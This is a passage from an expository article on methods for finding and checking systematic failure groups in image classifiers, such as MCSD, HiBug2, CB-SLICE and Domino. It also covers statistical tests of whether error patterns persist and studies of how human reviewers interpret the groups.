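The second term brings correctly classified images into the group. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an isolated error with a loss of 1 adds 1 to the total. A correct image with a loss of 0.05 and 12 links to the group adds 1.25, so the program selects it over the error. The group's accuracy then indicates how well the network does on that whole kind of image. In a collection of chest X-rays, the network was right on 91.0% of the healthy patients but only 63.3% of those in the group, and all the images sampled from the group were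 side views. In street scenes, the method picked out pedestrians at night, whom the network was worse at detecting.

MCSD beat the older methods on 886 public test cases from the Domino benchmark. The table shows the percentage of the top ten images that belonged to the planted group. Spotlight, another 2022 method, looks for dense regions with high loss.

| Method | Correlated feature | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
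|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, the average number of links per image in a group. This is weaker evidence because MCSD directly maximises compactness.

The analyst has to choose the group's size in advance. Yu and colleagues prove that a group of the full chosen size can always be optimal, because adding an image never lowers the total. The program therefore returns a group of that size even if the errors are scattered, and if the real failure group is smaller, the program fills the remaining places with other images.

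### Describing the images first

All these methods group images first and then identify what they have in common. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts with the attributes and uses them to form the groups. A multimodal language model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole picture, then tags every image, for example with "object color: white". The program goes through combinations of tags and reports those for which accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the overall figure. The tags describe each group, which includes every image that matches them, whether or not it was classified correctly.

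The number of combinations grows quickly, but adding a tag to a combination never increases the number of images that match it, so the program can skip all extensions of any combination with fewer than ten images. It also builds larger combinations only from smaller ones that passed this test. For combinations of four attributes, these shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than trying every combination.

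On five kinds of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears, the program reported 1,086 groups for a standard ResNet-18 network, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on pictures and text. One of ResNet-18's groups consisted of white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which the network confused with polar bears.

A thousand groups are too many to read, and some probably arose by chance. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 78% before Chen and colleagues retrained it. At that accuracy, about one in 20 random groups of ten images would meet the criterion by having five or more errors. For a classifier with 98.1% accuracy, three errors in ten images would be enough, but only about one random group in 1,300 would have that many. The groups did help to choose new training images. Adding images from the worst groups raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for the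 same number of random images.

*LADDER* (2024) also uses language to find failure groups, using a model that represents images and text in the same space. It defines a failure group as the images of a class that lack some attribute and have an error rate well above that of the whole class. This works for small groups but can miss large ones. If 80% of a class lacks the attribute, the error rate of those images can be at most 1.25 times that of the class, even if the network makes no errors on the other 20%. Comparing images without the attribute to images with it avoids this problem.

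Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, object to fixed thresholds for the error rate because a noisy group can exceed one by chance. Their method starts from hypotheses, which describe in words the inputs on which the model may fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the description. If the hypothesis is right, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. The program sorts the objects by score, measures this trend within a sliding window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

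Choosing the steepest of many slopes makes chance findings more likely, particularly since a window may contain as few as five objects. However, a version based on rank correlation and a significance test did about as well. The method is mainly for object detection, where one image can contain both errors and correct predictions. On a set of failures that experts had described, a language model judged 74% of the method's 102 groups relevant to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666.

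No method has done best in every test. Zhang and colleagues also list results for bird photographs, where the known failures are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. All of Domino's top ten images belonged to the right groups, compared with 86% for *LADDER*. On a harder collection with many more contexts, *LADDER* scored 32% to 54%, compared with 24% to 27% for Domino.

### When to start with the errors alone

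The newest of these methods, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026), goes back to using only errors. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "the right-hand digit is a 3", and then compute the class from those concepts. *CB-SLICE* takes the misclassified validation images and finds the concepts that most affect the network's predictions on them. It clusters the images by the network's scores for these concepts, then names the concepts that best explain each cluster.

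In one test, a network had to add two MNIST digits, each from 0 to 3. CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the network classified a 3 on the right as a 2 and output 5 instead of 6. As in the YASENN experiment, the errors alone were enough to show that the network confused two digits.

The table shows the share of top-ten images that belonged to the planted groups, for models that learned concepts and classes together.

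| Collection | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 83% | 62% | 25% |
| Faces | 84% | 64% | 40% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 91% | 86% | 50% |
| Sums of two digits | 100% | 41% | 50% |

Domino's 62% on birds is far below the 100% that Zhang and colleagues list. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues used a validation set in which few birds had the unusual background, as in the training data. Such a set is more realistic, because developers who don't know about a failure can't collect extra examples of it.

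They suggest that CB-SLICE performs best because correctly classified images can't obscure the failures. The comparison doesn't prove this, since CB-SLICE also had concept labels that included the planted attributes, such as the background. Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing Domino's model of all the images with a clustering of only the misclassified images in each class. When the planted failure was wrong labels, precision more than doubled for every type of embedding except metadata alone. But this was a preliminary experiment with a single run.

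Both results are consistent with the digit classifier's figures, where 19 confused fours and nines make up a tenth of the error set but only 0.2% of the test images. Fitting only the errors is therefore a good first step when a classifier is accurate and the analyst does not yet know what to look for. It also suits errors that may go in both directions. Sometimes it is the only option, for example when a bank hears from customers whose cheques its software misread but keeps no record of the other cheques.

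The next step is to check the first impression against correctly classified images. One of CB-SLICE's groups contained landbirds on water that the network misclassified as waterbirds. The background may have misled the network, but it could not be the only cause, because the network classified about 80% of all landbirds on water correctly. Konforti and colleagues noticed that the network had also misclassified these birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the collection were waterbirds, so the combination of mistaken size and background is a better explanation.

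When a classifier makes hundreds of errors per class, the correct images are less likely to obscure the pattern, and a method such as MCSD or HiBug2 can provide error rates from the start. These methods also suit an analyst who already suspects that a classifier relies on tags, tubes or backgrounds, because the most informative images may be ones that the classifier gets right.

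## When an error pattern counts as persistent

Zharov and colleagues report finding persistent patterns among the misclassified digits, but they don't define "persistent". The word could mean four things, and each needs its own test.

| The pattern recurs | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Among the present errors | Nothing | Compare the group's errors with those in randomly shuffled data |
| On fresh images | The images | Describe the group in words, find new images that fit, and measure the error rate |
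| In a retrained network | The random start of training | Train several copies and measure the group's error rate in each |
| In a refitted explanation | The tree settings or the error set | Refit the trees many times and check which images stay together |

An error pattern can recur on new images but disappear when the network is retrained. If a network keeps misreading a certain shape of 4 on new cheques, the bank that uses it has a problem, even if a retrained copy would read the shape correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether networks in general misread the shape needs to test retrained copies.

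### Could the group be due to chance?

Suppose that 60 test digits fit the description of a group and the network gets 30 of them wrong. The error rate is 50%, but another 60 digits of the same kind might give 45% or 58%. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, use a standard formula for the uncertainty of an error rate $\nu$ measured on $n$ images:

$$\nu \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is about 2. With 30 errors in 60 images, the square root is 0.065, so the interval runs from 37% to 63%. Even its lower end is almost 20 times the base error rate of 1.9%. With 3 errors in 6 images, the interval would run from 9% to 91%.

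The formula assumes that the analyst chose the group before counting its errors. Someone who looks at many groups and reports the worst one has to correct for that search. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the accepted risk of a mistake, here 5%, by the number of groups. For 128 groups, the most that the YASENN trees allowed, $z$ rises to about 3.5 and the interval widens to between 27% and 73%. Even the lower end is still far above the base rate.

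A shuffling test checks directly whether chance could have produced such a group. The analyst first sorts all 10,000 test images into groups of equal size, without using any information about which ones the network got wrong. The test then has four steps:

1. Find the highest number of errors in any group.
2. Reassign the 190 errors to images at random, leave the groups as they are, and find the highest number again.
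3. Repeat the second step thousands of times.
4. Compute the fraction of shuffles in which the highest number was at least as high as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

With 1,000 groups of ten, about half of the shuffles would contain a group with three or more errors, so a 30% error rate in the worst group could easily be due to chance. Only about 2% of the shuffles would contain a group with four or more. The test accounts for the number of groups because it uses the worst group from each shuffle.

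This version doesn't work for an errors-only fit, where every image in every group is an error. The analyst can instead shuffle the codes among the 190 errors. Suppose 19 of the errors are confusions between 4 and 9, and 12 errors share a code. A random set of 12 errors would contain 1.2 of these confusions on average and would have a less than 1% chance of containing five or more.

But a low p-value would partly result from how the codes are made. The trees predict logits, so the codes tend to separate predicted classes anyway. A fairer test would use information from outside the network. For example, a reader who hasn't seen the codes could judge whether the top of each digit is half closed.

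### Fresh digits from QMNIST

The creators of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the original handwriting collection. They adjusted their own version of the lost image processing until its output matched the known MNIST digits almost pixel for pixel. The result is called QMNIST.

All the classifiers tested did slightly worse on the new digits. The error rate of a LeNet rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and that of a more modern ResNet-18 from 0.41% to 0.51%. An analyst should therefore compare a group's error rate on the new digits with the overall error rate on the same digits. A network with 98.1% accuracy would make about 950 errors on the new digits, or somewhat more.

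Readers could test the group of fours and nines by picking out the fresh digits that fit a fixed description, such as "a 4 or 9 with a half-closed top". If 0.6% of the digits fit, as in the example with 60 images, the group would contain 300 digits, and an error rate of 50% would have an interval from 44% to 56%. Chen and colleagues also note that a model's performance on a larger group is more likely to carry over to unseen images.

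The same 250 high school students wrote half of the official test set and about half of the new digits, so a few students who write an unusual 4 could produce the same group in both sets. Yadav and Bottou also recovered the writer of each digit, so an analyst can check how many people wrote the digits in the group. If 100 people wrote its 300 digits, the pattern probably reflects a common way of writing, but if three people wrote them, it may reflect only their handwriting.

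The other half of the official test set comes from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose neat digits cause few of the errors. For studying errors, the MNIST test set is therefore effectively closer to 5,000 images than 10,000.

### The same confusion in an unrelated classifier

The evidence that pairs of classes stay confused is better than the evidence that particular groups do. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) reports that when models trained on images and text confuse two classes, they often repeat the confusion on unseen examples.

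The confusion between 4 and 9 also stands out in Nouri's 2025 classifier, which was 98.54% accurate. Counting both directions, it accounts for 20 of about 204 errors, whereas an even spread over the 90 possible confusions would give four or five. The most frequent confusion in one direction was a 3 read as an 8, with 12 cases.

Nouri pooled all 70,000 MNIST digits and drew a new test set of 14,000, of which only about 2,000 come from the official test set. The confusion therefore recurred with a different kind of network and mostly different images. However, Nouri's result replicates only the pair of classes. Nobody has checked whether his 20 errors would form a group in the layer trees or look like the two digits printed in the YASENN paper.

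### How much overlap would chance produce?

Retraining a network usually changes its initial weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Suppose that two copies each make 190 errors on the same 10,000 test images. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{190}{10{,}000} \times \frac{190}{10{,}000} = 3.61$$

Nine or more shared errors would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If the copies shared 95 errors, half of each error set, that would be 26 times the number expected by chance.

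Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, examine a measure that makes such comparisons possible for networks of any accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of images that both networks get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction expected from independent networks with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means the networks' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

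Two networks with 98.1% accuracy would agree in this sense on 96.3% of the images even if their errors were independent, because both are nearly always right. If they shared 95 errors, they would agree on 98.1%, and $\kappa$ would be 0.49. Klein and colleagues show that for equally accurate networks, this $\kappa$ corresponds to the overlap that would result if one network copied 49% of its right and wrong answers from the other and made the rest independently.

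They recommend computing an interval for $\kappa$ by repeatedly resampling the test images with replacement and recalculating $\kappa$. The measure is unreliable for nearly perfect classifiers. If one network makes no errors, $\kappa$ is 0 however the other performs. Each network would make only about eight errors on a sample of 400 digits, so an analyst should use the whole test set.

### Single images flip while the group remains

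A low overlap between two copies doesn't rule out a persistent group. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. After long training, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Results on individual images varied much more. The network classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. It classified both correctly in 21.8%, almost exactly the product of the two rates, so whether a run failed on one image gave almost no information about whether it failed on the other.

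Now suppose that a group contains 60 two-class digits, and each retrained copy has an even chance of misclassifying each one, independently of the others. Every copy makes about 30 errors in the group, and nearly always between 22 and 38. But two copies share only about 15 of these errors, and only about two of the 60 digits are misclassified by all of five retrained copies. Requiring the same images to fail each time would rule out this group, even though it produces about 30 errors in every copy. The group's error rate is therefore a better test of persistence than a list of its misclassified images.

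The top two scores for the misread 4 in the YASENN experiment were nearly tied, so a retrained copy could easily classify it differently. It's harder to predict how a retrained copy would classify the misread 9, because the 0.98 confidence in the wrong digit comes from a single copy. In the relabelling study by Pavlovic and colleagues, training on soft labels made results more stable across random starts.

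In Jordan's experiments, errors on different images were independent only after long training. After four passes through the training images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.56 percentage points, whereas independent errors would have given 0.22, so errors on different images must have risen and fallen together. The YASENN network had five passes, although on much easier images, so its group might also shrink or grow as a whole from one copy to the next. Checking this would take more than one retrained copy.

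### Errors that many models share

Networks also share errors when they differ in more than their random initialization. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 ImageNet networks that differed in factors such as architecture, learning rate or the order of the training images. $\kappa$ was about 0.7 whichever factor was changed. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and wrong on 14.3%. If the networks had been independent and the images equally hard, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% and wrong on practically none.

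Meding and colleagues then compared 11 models of very different kinds. They called an image "trivial" if at least 10 of the models classified it correctly, and "impossible" if at least 10 misclassified it. Of the images, 46.0% were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Once they removed both kinds, $\kappa$ fell close to zero for many pairs of models. The models therefore agreed mainly because some images were easy or hard for all of them.

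Those models are now old, but newer studies also find many shared errors. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier to recognise land cover from the light spectrum of each pixel in an aerial image. With one random seed, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. They also all misclassified 1,156 of these with all four other seeds. In 83% of the wrong predictions on the 1,779 pixels, a classifier mistook class 8 for class 15. Both this confusion and many of the individual errors were therefore persistent. However, all the classifiers were trained on the same pixels, so a gap in that data could have caused the errors they shared.

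Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested for shared errors on images of skin conditions. They shuffled each network's errors across the images separately, keeping its total number of errors the same, and counted the images that every network got wrong. In 100,000 shuffles, this count was usually between 0 and 3, compared with 823 before shuffling.

The test rules out the idea that all images are equally hard, but it doesn't identify what makes some harder. Cino and colleagues therefore showed some of the shared errors to six experienced dermatologists, who had not learned from the networks' training set. Their diagnoses matched the recorded ones 29.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for images that every network had classified correctly. This comparison probably overstates how much the shared errors differ from typical images. Some of the difficult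 images were also blurred.

Wrong labels can produce the same result, since every good classifier will disagree with them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. According to a recent human relabelling, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, and no classifier had correctly named anything in those pictures.

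Guo's evidence on wrong labels is stronger than that of Meding and colleagues, who concluded that such labels played only a minor part. Guo had people's judgements of every image, while Meding and colleagues relied on a program to find wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, where wrong labels are rare, about half of the few images that passed Guo's strictest tests were also mislabelled. If every retrained copy and every other architecture misclassifies a digit, an analyst should have people check its label before treating the error as a weakness of the networks.

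### Why deterministic trees can still be unstable

Zharov and colleagues list determinism as an advantage of their tree procedure, since the same images and settings produce the same trees. But a deterministic procedure can still be very unstable, producing quite different trees from a slightly different set of images, because a tiny change in the data may push a split across a threshold.

In the errors-only fit, for example, the tree makes a split only if it reduces impurity by at least 0.9. If the average logits for 4 and 9 in a group of 19 errors each differ by 7.1 from those of the other 171, separating the group reduces impurity by 0.907, so the group gets its own leaf. If the analyst removes one image from the group and the averages stay the same, the reduction falls to 0.869, and the remaining 18 images no longer get a separate leaf.

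When several splits are equally good, the result is deterministic only if the user fixes the random seed. Otherwise scikit-learn, which Zharov and colleagues used, picks one at random. Ties are likely with only 190 images and thousands of activations, because many activations can divide the images in the same way. The choice doesn't affect how that split divides the fitted images, but it can change the codes of new images.

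An analyst can measure stability by drawing 190 images from the error set at random, with repeats, and refitting the trees. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the errors, but the new trees can assign codes to those too. After a few hundred refits, the analyst counts how often each pair of errors received the same code. The analyst counts pairs because codes can't be compared between refits, since leaf 3 in one tree doesn't correspond to leaf 3 in another.

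The analyst can use the same count when varying the depth or the minimum impurity decrease. Larger trees separate more pairs, so the count for one pair is hard to interpret without the average for all pairs at the same setting. If the misread 4 and the misread 9 shared a code in 80% of the refits and an average pair did so in 10%, their grouping would not depend on one particular threshold. If the figures were 30% and 25%, the grouping would be mostly due to chance in the particular fit.

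## Showing the groups to a human reviewer

Even when a group stays together across refits, a reviewer still has to look at it, say what the images have in common and decide whether to act on it. What the reviewer notices depends partly on how a tool displays the group.

### What each display shows and hides

Zharov and colleagues displayed their groups as average images, individual members and maps of inspector coefficients. An average image shows roughly where the strokes lie, but an average of clear fours and clear nines can look the same as an average of ambiguous digits.

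Showing individual members avoids that problem. For the group of fours and nines, the YASENN paper prints two members with the network's probabilities for 4 and 9. A reviewer can see from these how confident the network was in each mistake, but someone who has just read "0.44 for 9 and 0.42 for 4" is likely to look for both digits in the image. It is safer to show the image first and the probabilities afterwards. Two members also reveal little about the rest of the group, especially if somebody picked them because they fit the description.

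For the groups of sevens, the paper prints the signs of the logistic regression's coefficients as an image, with light pixels for positive and dark pixels for negative. This map shows where the group differs from other digits, which an average image can't do. But it shows only signs, so a coefficient of 0.001 looks the same as a coefficient of 5, and large areas of the map may hardly matter.

A grid of about 20 images shows how much a group's members vary. Tools usually fill it with the most typical members, which leaves out the unusual ones. Some grids put a red border around each error so the reviewer can see how many of the images the network got wrong. If the groups were fit only to errors, every image would have a red border.

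A reviewer may see many images and still not know which part of them matters. Singla and colleagues give an example from Barlow, their method for describing failures with the features of a robust network. The photographs that most strongly activated one feature all contained sky, water and ground, and heatmaps highlighting the responsible region showed that the feature responded to the ground. For another feature, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one picture, its tail in another and its face in a third. The researchers then altered the pictures step by step to increase the feature's value, a technique they call a feature attack. This exaggerated the limbs and tail, which suggested that the feature responded to them.

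### Barlow's studies with crowd workers and engineers

Singla and colleagues tested these displays on 312 crowd workers. They took 120 sets of ImageNet images, where the images in each set shared a label or a prediction, and chose the ten features per set that carried the most information about failure, for a total of 1,200 features. For each feature, the workers saw the six most activating images, their heatmaps and the feature attacks, then described the feature in words and rated how easy it was to describe. Nearly every feature received answers from five workers, for a total of 5,971 answers.

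For more than 800 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were above the midpoint of a five-point scale. When asked which views helped most, workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%.

In the second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour with the tool. They imagined they were on a team about to deploy an ImageNet classifier and had to find out where it fails. Each examined two sets of images with a small decision tree that showed the error rate and error coverage of every branch. The researchers picked the first set from five whose features crowd workers found easy to describe, and chose the second at random.

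All 14 participants could describe the features in at least one set, and 10 could do so in both. The other four had trouble with features that combined two things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't tell how a feature's appearance changed with its value. They wanted to see more than five examples. Several participants noticed features unrelated to the class. One said that a feature used for seat belts looked like a hair detector.

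The most popular remedy was collecting more data. One participant would have checked whether most tiger cats in the training images had a green background and, if so, added more varied photographs. This participant also suggested that the network should use more features to recognise zebra patterns and spatulas, because it relied on the same ones for both.

Both studies measured whether people could describe a feature and whether they found the tool useful, but neither checked whether the descriptions were true of the classifier's failures on other images.

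### Are the reviewers' hypotheses correct?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran that check in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to recognise which objects appear in everyday photographs and looked at its misses for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each of these five objects, they produced four groups with each of three methods, or 60 groups in all. Domino groups images by appearance, label and prediction. PlaneSpot clusters images by the network's last hidden layer and its confidence. The third method drew misclassified images at random, to imitate a developer who looks through unsorted errors.

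The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each of them reviewed 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each group. For every group, the participant:

1. looked at 40 random images of the object and the network's overall accuracy on it,
2. looked at the top 20 images of the group, with red borders around the errors,
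3. wrote a hypothesis about where the network fails,
4. marked the images that fit the hypothesis and rated how hard it was to write.

This produced 180 hypotheses. To test one, the researchers used CLIP, the model that compares pictures with captions, to rank the images of that object by how well they matched the text. They checked up to 80 of the best matches by hand and kept up to 40 that fit. For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 fitting images, which left 136 to test. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on these images than on a comparison sample of the same object.

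| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. With samples this small, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for PlaneSpot. Participants also found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors.

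Domino's true lead may be somewhat smaller than measured, because Domino grouped the images with CLIP and the researchers used CLIP again to find the images for the test. They also searched the test set the groups came from, so a sample could include images the participant had already seen.

The way test images are chosen affects the network's measured accuracy. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views highest. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore compared each sample with another that CLIP had retrieved. In a small trial with five hypotheses, they also tried ranking images by how much better they matched the hypothesis than the plain object name. Among the images that actually fit the hypotheses, the network's accuracy was 30% with this ranking and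 47% with the original one. The main findings held under both rankings.

Reviewers often disagreed about what they saw. All three reviewers wrote equivalent hypotheses for only ten of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 groups, they wrote three different hypotheses. Different hypotheses can both be correct, since a network might miss both distant skis and skis half buried in snow. But a team that relies on one reviewer's description will often get a different answer than another reviewer would have given.

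### Why a coherent group can mislead

Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images in a group fit a reviewer's description and whether the reviewer's hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06), although developers of grouping methods have often counted a group as a success if most of its images fit one description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot.

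The likely reason is that these methods look for errors. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of giraffes next to zebras, and the network misses the giraffe in 34 of them, an error rate of 17%, the same as for giraffes in general. A method that searches for similar errors may still collect 20 of the 34 misses into one group. A reviewer then sees 20 misclassified photographs of giraffes with zebras and concludes that zebras cause the errors. The description fits every image in the group, but the hypothesis is wrong, and the reviewer can't tell because the group leaves out the 166 photographs that the network got right.

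A fit to only the misclassified images always has this problem. Several participants asked for the missing evidence, including one who wanted to retrieve other images from the collection to see how good the hypothesis was. Most tools retrieve the images most similar to those that support the hypothesis, so Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should deliberately show images that contradict it.

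### Descriptions written by a model

A language model can write the description instead. Early tools chose from a fixed list of phrases, which sometimes gave results like "a photo of setup by banana", an example that Chen and colleagues quote. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, had models write free text about the errors of object detectors, which must draw a box around each object they recognise. Their system works in four steps:

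1. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, describes the area of the error and its surroundings, including the weather and the light.
2. GPT-3.5, a text model, reads these answers and asks LLaVA up to ten further questions.
3. GPT-3.5 writes a short explanation of each error.
4. The system discards the most unusual explanations in a group, and GPT-3.5 summarises the rest.

Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and autonomous driving tried the system on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. They also rated explanations for detectors they had not analysed. Yan and colleagues report that the experts agreed that an explanation was correct in 65% of the ratings, were neutral in 21% and disagreed in 14%. The ratings are opinions about the displayed errors, and nobody tested the explanations on new images.

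One poorly rated explanation concerned dogs lying among towels and pillows. According to the summary, the detector had mistaken the towels and pillows for parts of the dog. Probably it had instead found only part of the dog, or something had covered the rest. Most of the explanations for the individual errors were sound, but GPT-3.5 introduced the mistake when it combined them. It had only text to work from, so it could not check its summary against the pictures.

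The experts also found errors in the labels. In some pictures, the detector had correctly found a car that the labeller had missed. When Yan and colleagues applied the system to a well-known collection of bird photographs, one group consisted of towhees, photographed in forests, that the collection wrongly labels as waterbirds.

Yan and colleagues also let the experts test their own ideas. One suspected that the car detector had trouble with snow, searched for cars in snowy weather and got a group with 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The system reported a recall of 0.27, meaning that the detector found 27% of the cars in the group, compared with about 78% of all cars. With 8 misses, that implies only 3 detected cars. The search is also biased towards the hypothesis, because it looks through explanations of errors and then adds only correct detections that closely resemble one of those errors.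 It may therefore have left out cars that the detector found easily in other snowy scenes. A fair test would start with all snowy pictures.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (September 2026) uses GPT-5 mini, a newer model than GPT-3.5 and LLaVA. The method shows the model ten images from a group at once and asks for five descriptive words, most important first. The researchers checked the leading words by hand for eight of the nine groups found in dog photographs. The words fit 79% to 100% of the images, depending on the group. But the method left 53% of the test photographs ungrouped, so they have no description.

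A word can fit the images without explaining the errors. In another test, on military vehicles from three videos, the classifier was right on only 44% of the images in the worst group. Nearly all of that group's images came from one video with poor image quality. The model described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", but words like "angle" and "lighting" could apply to any picture, and the description left out the poor quality, which the researchers call obvious.

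The dogs show a different risk, which is that a convincing description can make a result look more certain than it is. The weakest group's description mentioned blur and low resolution, which could plausibly cause errors. But the group had only four errors in 14 images, an accuracy of 71% compared with 90% overall. A random group of that size would contain four or more errors about 4% of the time, and there were nine groups, so chance could also explain the result.

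Konforti and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a separate language model has no access to how the classifier reached its answer, so it can describe the images, but its explanation of the error is a guess. Their method, CB-SLICE, avoids this by naming concepts that the classifier itself computed.

A description is more trustworthy if a program tests it against correct predictions before anyone sees it. Zhang and colleagues' method checks whether errors become more frequent as objects fit a hypothesis better. It accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", because the error rate showed no consistent trend. It also rejected cars almost completely hidden by trees, because there were too few examples. Both rejected hypotheses sound sensible, and a reviewer who looked only at errors might have accepted them. The hypotheses that passed matched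 90% of the failures experts had described in advance.

### Which groups to look at first

Some methods return hundreds of groups, so reviewers need an order in which to look at them. Konforti and colleagues rank groups higher if their images lie close together and the classifier gave them the same wrong answer. They measure the agreement between the wrong answers as

$$MC = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l}{\ln L}$$

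where $p_l$ is the share of the group that the classifier assigned to class $l$, and $L$ is the number of classes. $MC$ is 1 if all predictions agree and 0 if they are spread evenly over all classes. The final score averages it with a measure of closeness, then lowers the result for small groups.

This ranking penalizes groups with errors in both directions. If the network predicted 4 for half of a group and 9 for the other half, $MC$ would be 0.70, and even with perfect closeness the average would be 0.85 instead of 1. The loss is modest with ten classes, but with only two, $MC$ would drop to 0 and the average to 0.5. An analyst who wants to find two-class images would therefore do better to rank by closeness alone.

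### Reviewing the fours and nines

Zharov and colleagues stopped after describing their group of fours and nines. The example below follows such a group from the display to a decision, using invented counts because the paper gives none.

Suppose the group has 12 misclassified digits. The reviewer sees them one at a time, without labels or predictions, and writes down what each looks like. Three are clear fours, one is a clear nine, and the other eight have a nearly closed loop at the top.

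The reviewer states a hypothesis specific enough for someone else to apply, such as "The network fails on fours and nines whose upper loop has a gap no wider than the pen stroke." "Looks like both a 4 and a 9" is too vague. A second person then applies the description to 50 digits. If the two people often disagree about which digits fit, they need to reword it.

To gather look-alikes, the reviewer can go through all of the roughly 2,000 fours and nines in the test set, again without seeing the predictions. At two seconds each, this takes a little over an hour. Searching for digits similar to the known errors would be quicker, but Johnson and colleagues showed that the search method can change the measured accuracy considerably.

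The reviewer can check a hypothesis by measuring the error rate among the digits that fit its description. Suppose the network got 16 of 40 such digits wrong. The error rate is 40%, with a margin of about 15 percentage points either way. If the network got 30 of the other fours and nines wrong, their error rate is only about 1.5%. However, eight of the 16 errors inspired the hypothesis. Without them, the rate is 8 out of 32, or 25%. This estimate is conservative because it removes errors but no correct answers. It is still far above 1.5%, so the hypothesis is worth testing on fresh digits. If the rate had been around 2%, the reviewer should have dropped the hypothesis.

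To find out how people read the digits, six people who don't know the labels read all 40 in random order. The table shows a possible result for the 16 errors.

| Readers' answers | Errors | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All name the digit that the network predicted | 2 | Check the label and correct it if it is wrong |
| They disagree | 9 | Pass such digits to a person, or train on split labels |
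| All name the labelled digit | 5 | Add training examples of this shape |

Correcting two test labels would raise the measured accuracy from 98.10% to 98.12% without changing the network. It can also distort the result if reviewers check only the labels of misclassified images, because they then find only the label mistakes that count against the network. A mislabeled digit still counts as a correct answer if the network predicted the same wrong label. The reviewers should therefore check the 24 correctly classified look-alikes by the same standard.

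A bank using the network could pass the nine disputed digits to a person who asks the customer. Suppose again that one error costs as much as ten manual checks. Passing on all 40 look-alikes would then cost 40 checks and prevent 16 errors, saving the equivalent of 160 checks. But the network's own probabilities can't identify these digits reliably, since it may assign 98% probability to a wrong answer. The bank would need another program to detect the nearly closed loop. If that program also flagged clear digits and sent a person more than 160 images in total, the checks would cost more than the errors they prevented.

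The five errors that everyone reads correctly are the best candidates for more training data. The new examples should come from many writers, and some should be held out for a later test.

Leaving the errors unfixed is also a reasonable choice. The 16 errors make up 0.16% of the test set, so fixing them all would raise accuracy only to 98.26%. If the errors do little harm and the shape is rare, the developer can just record the description and the error rate. Anyone who later wants to use the network in a region where people often write a 4 this way will know what to check.

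### What repairs do to other groups

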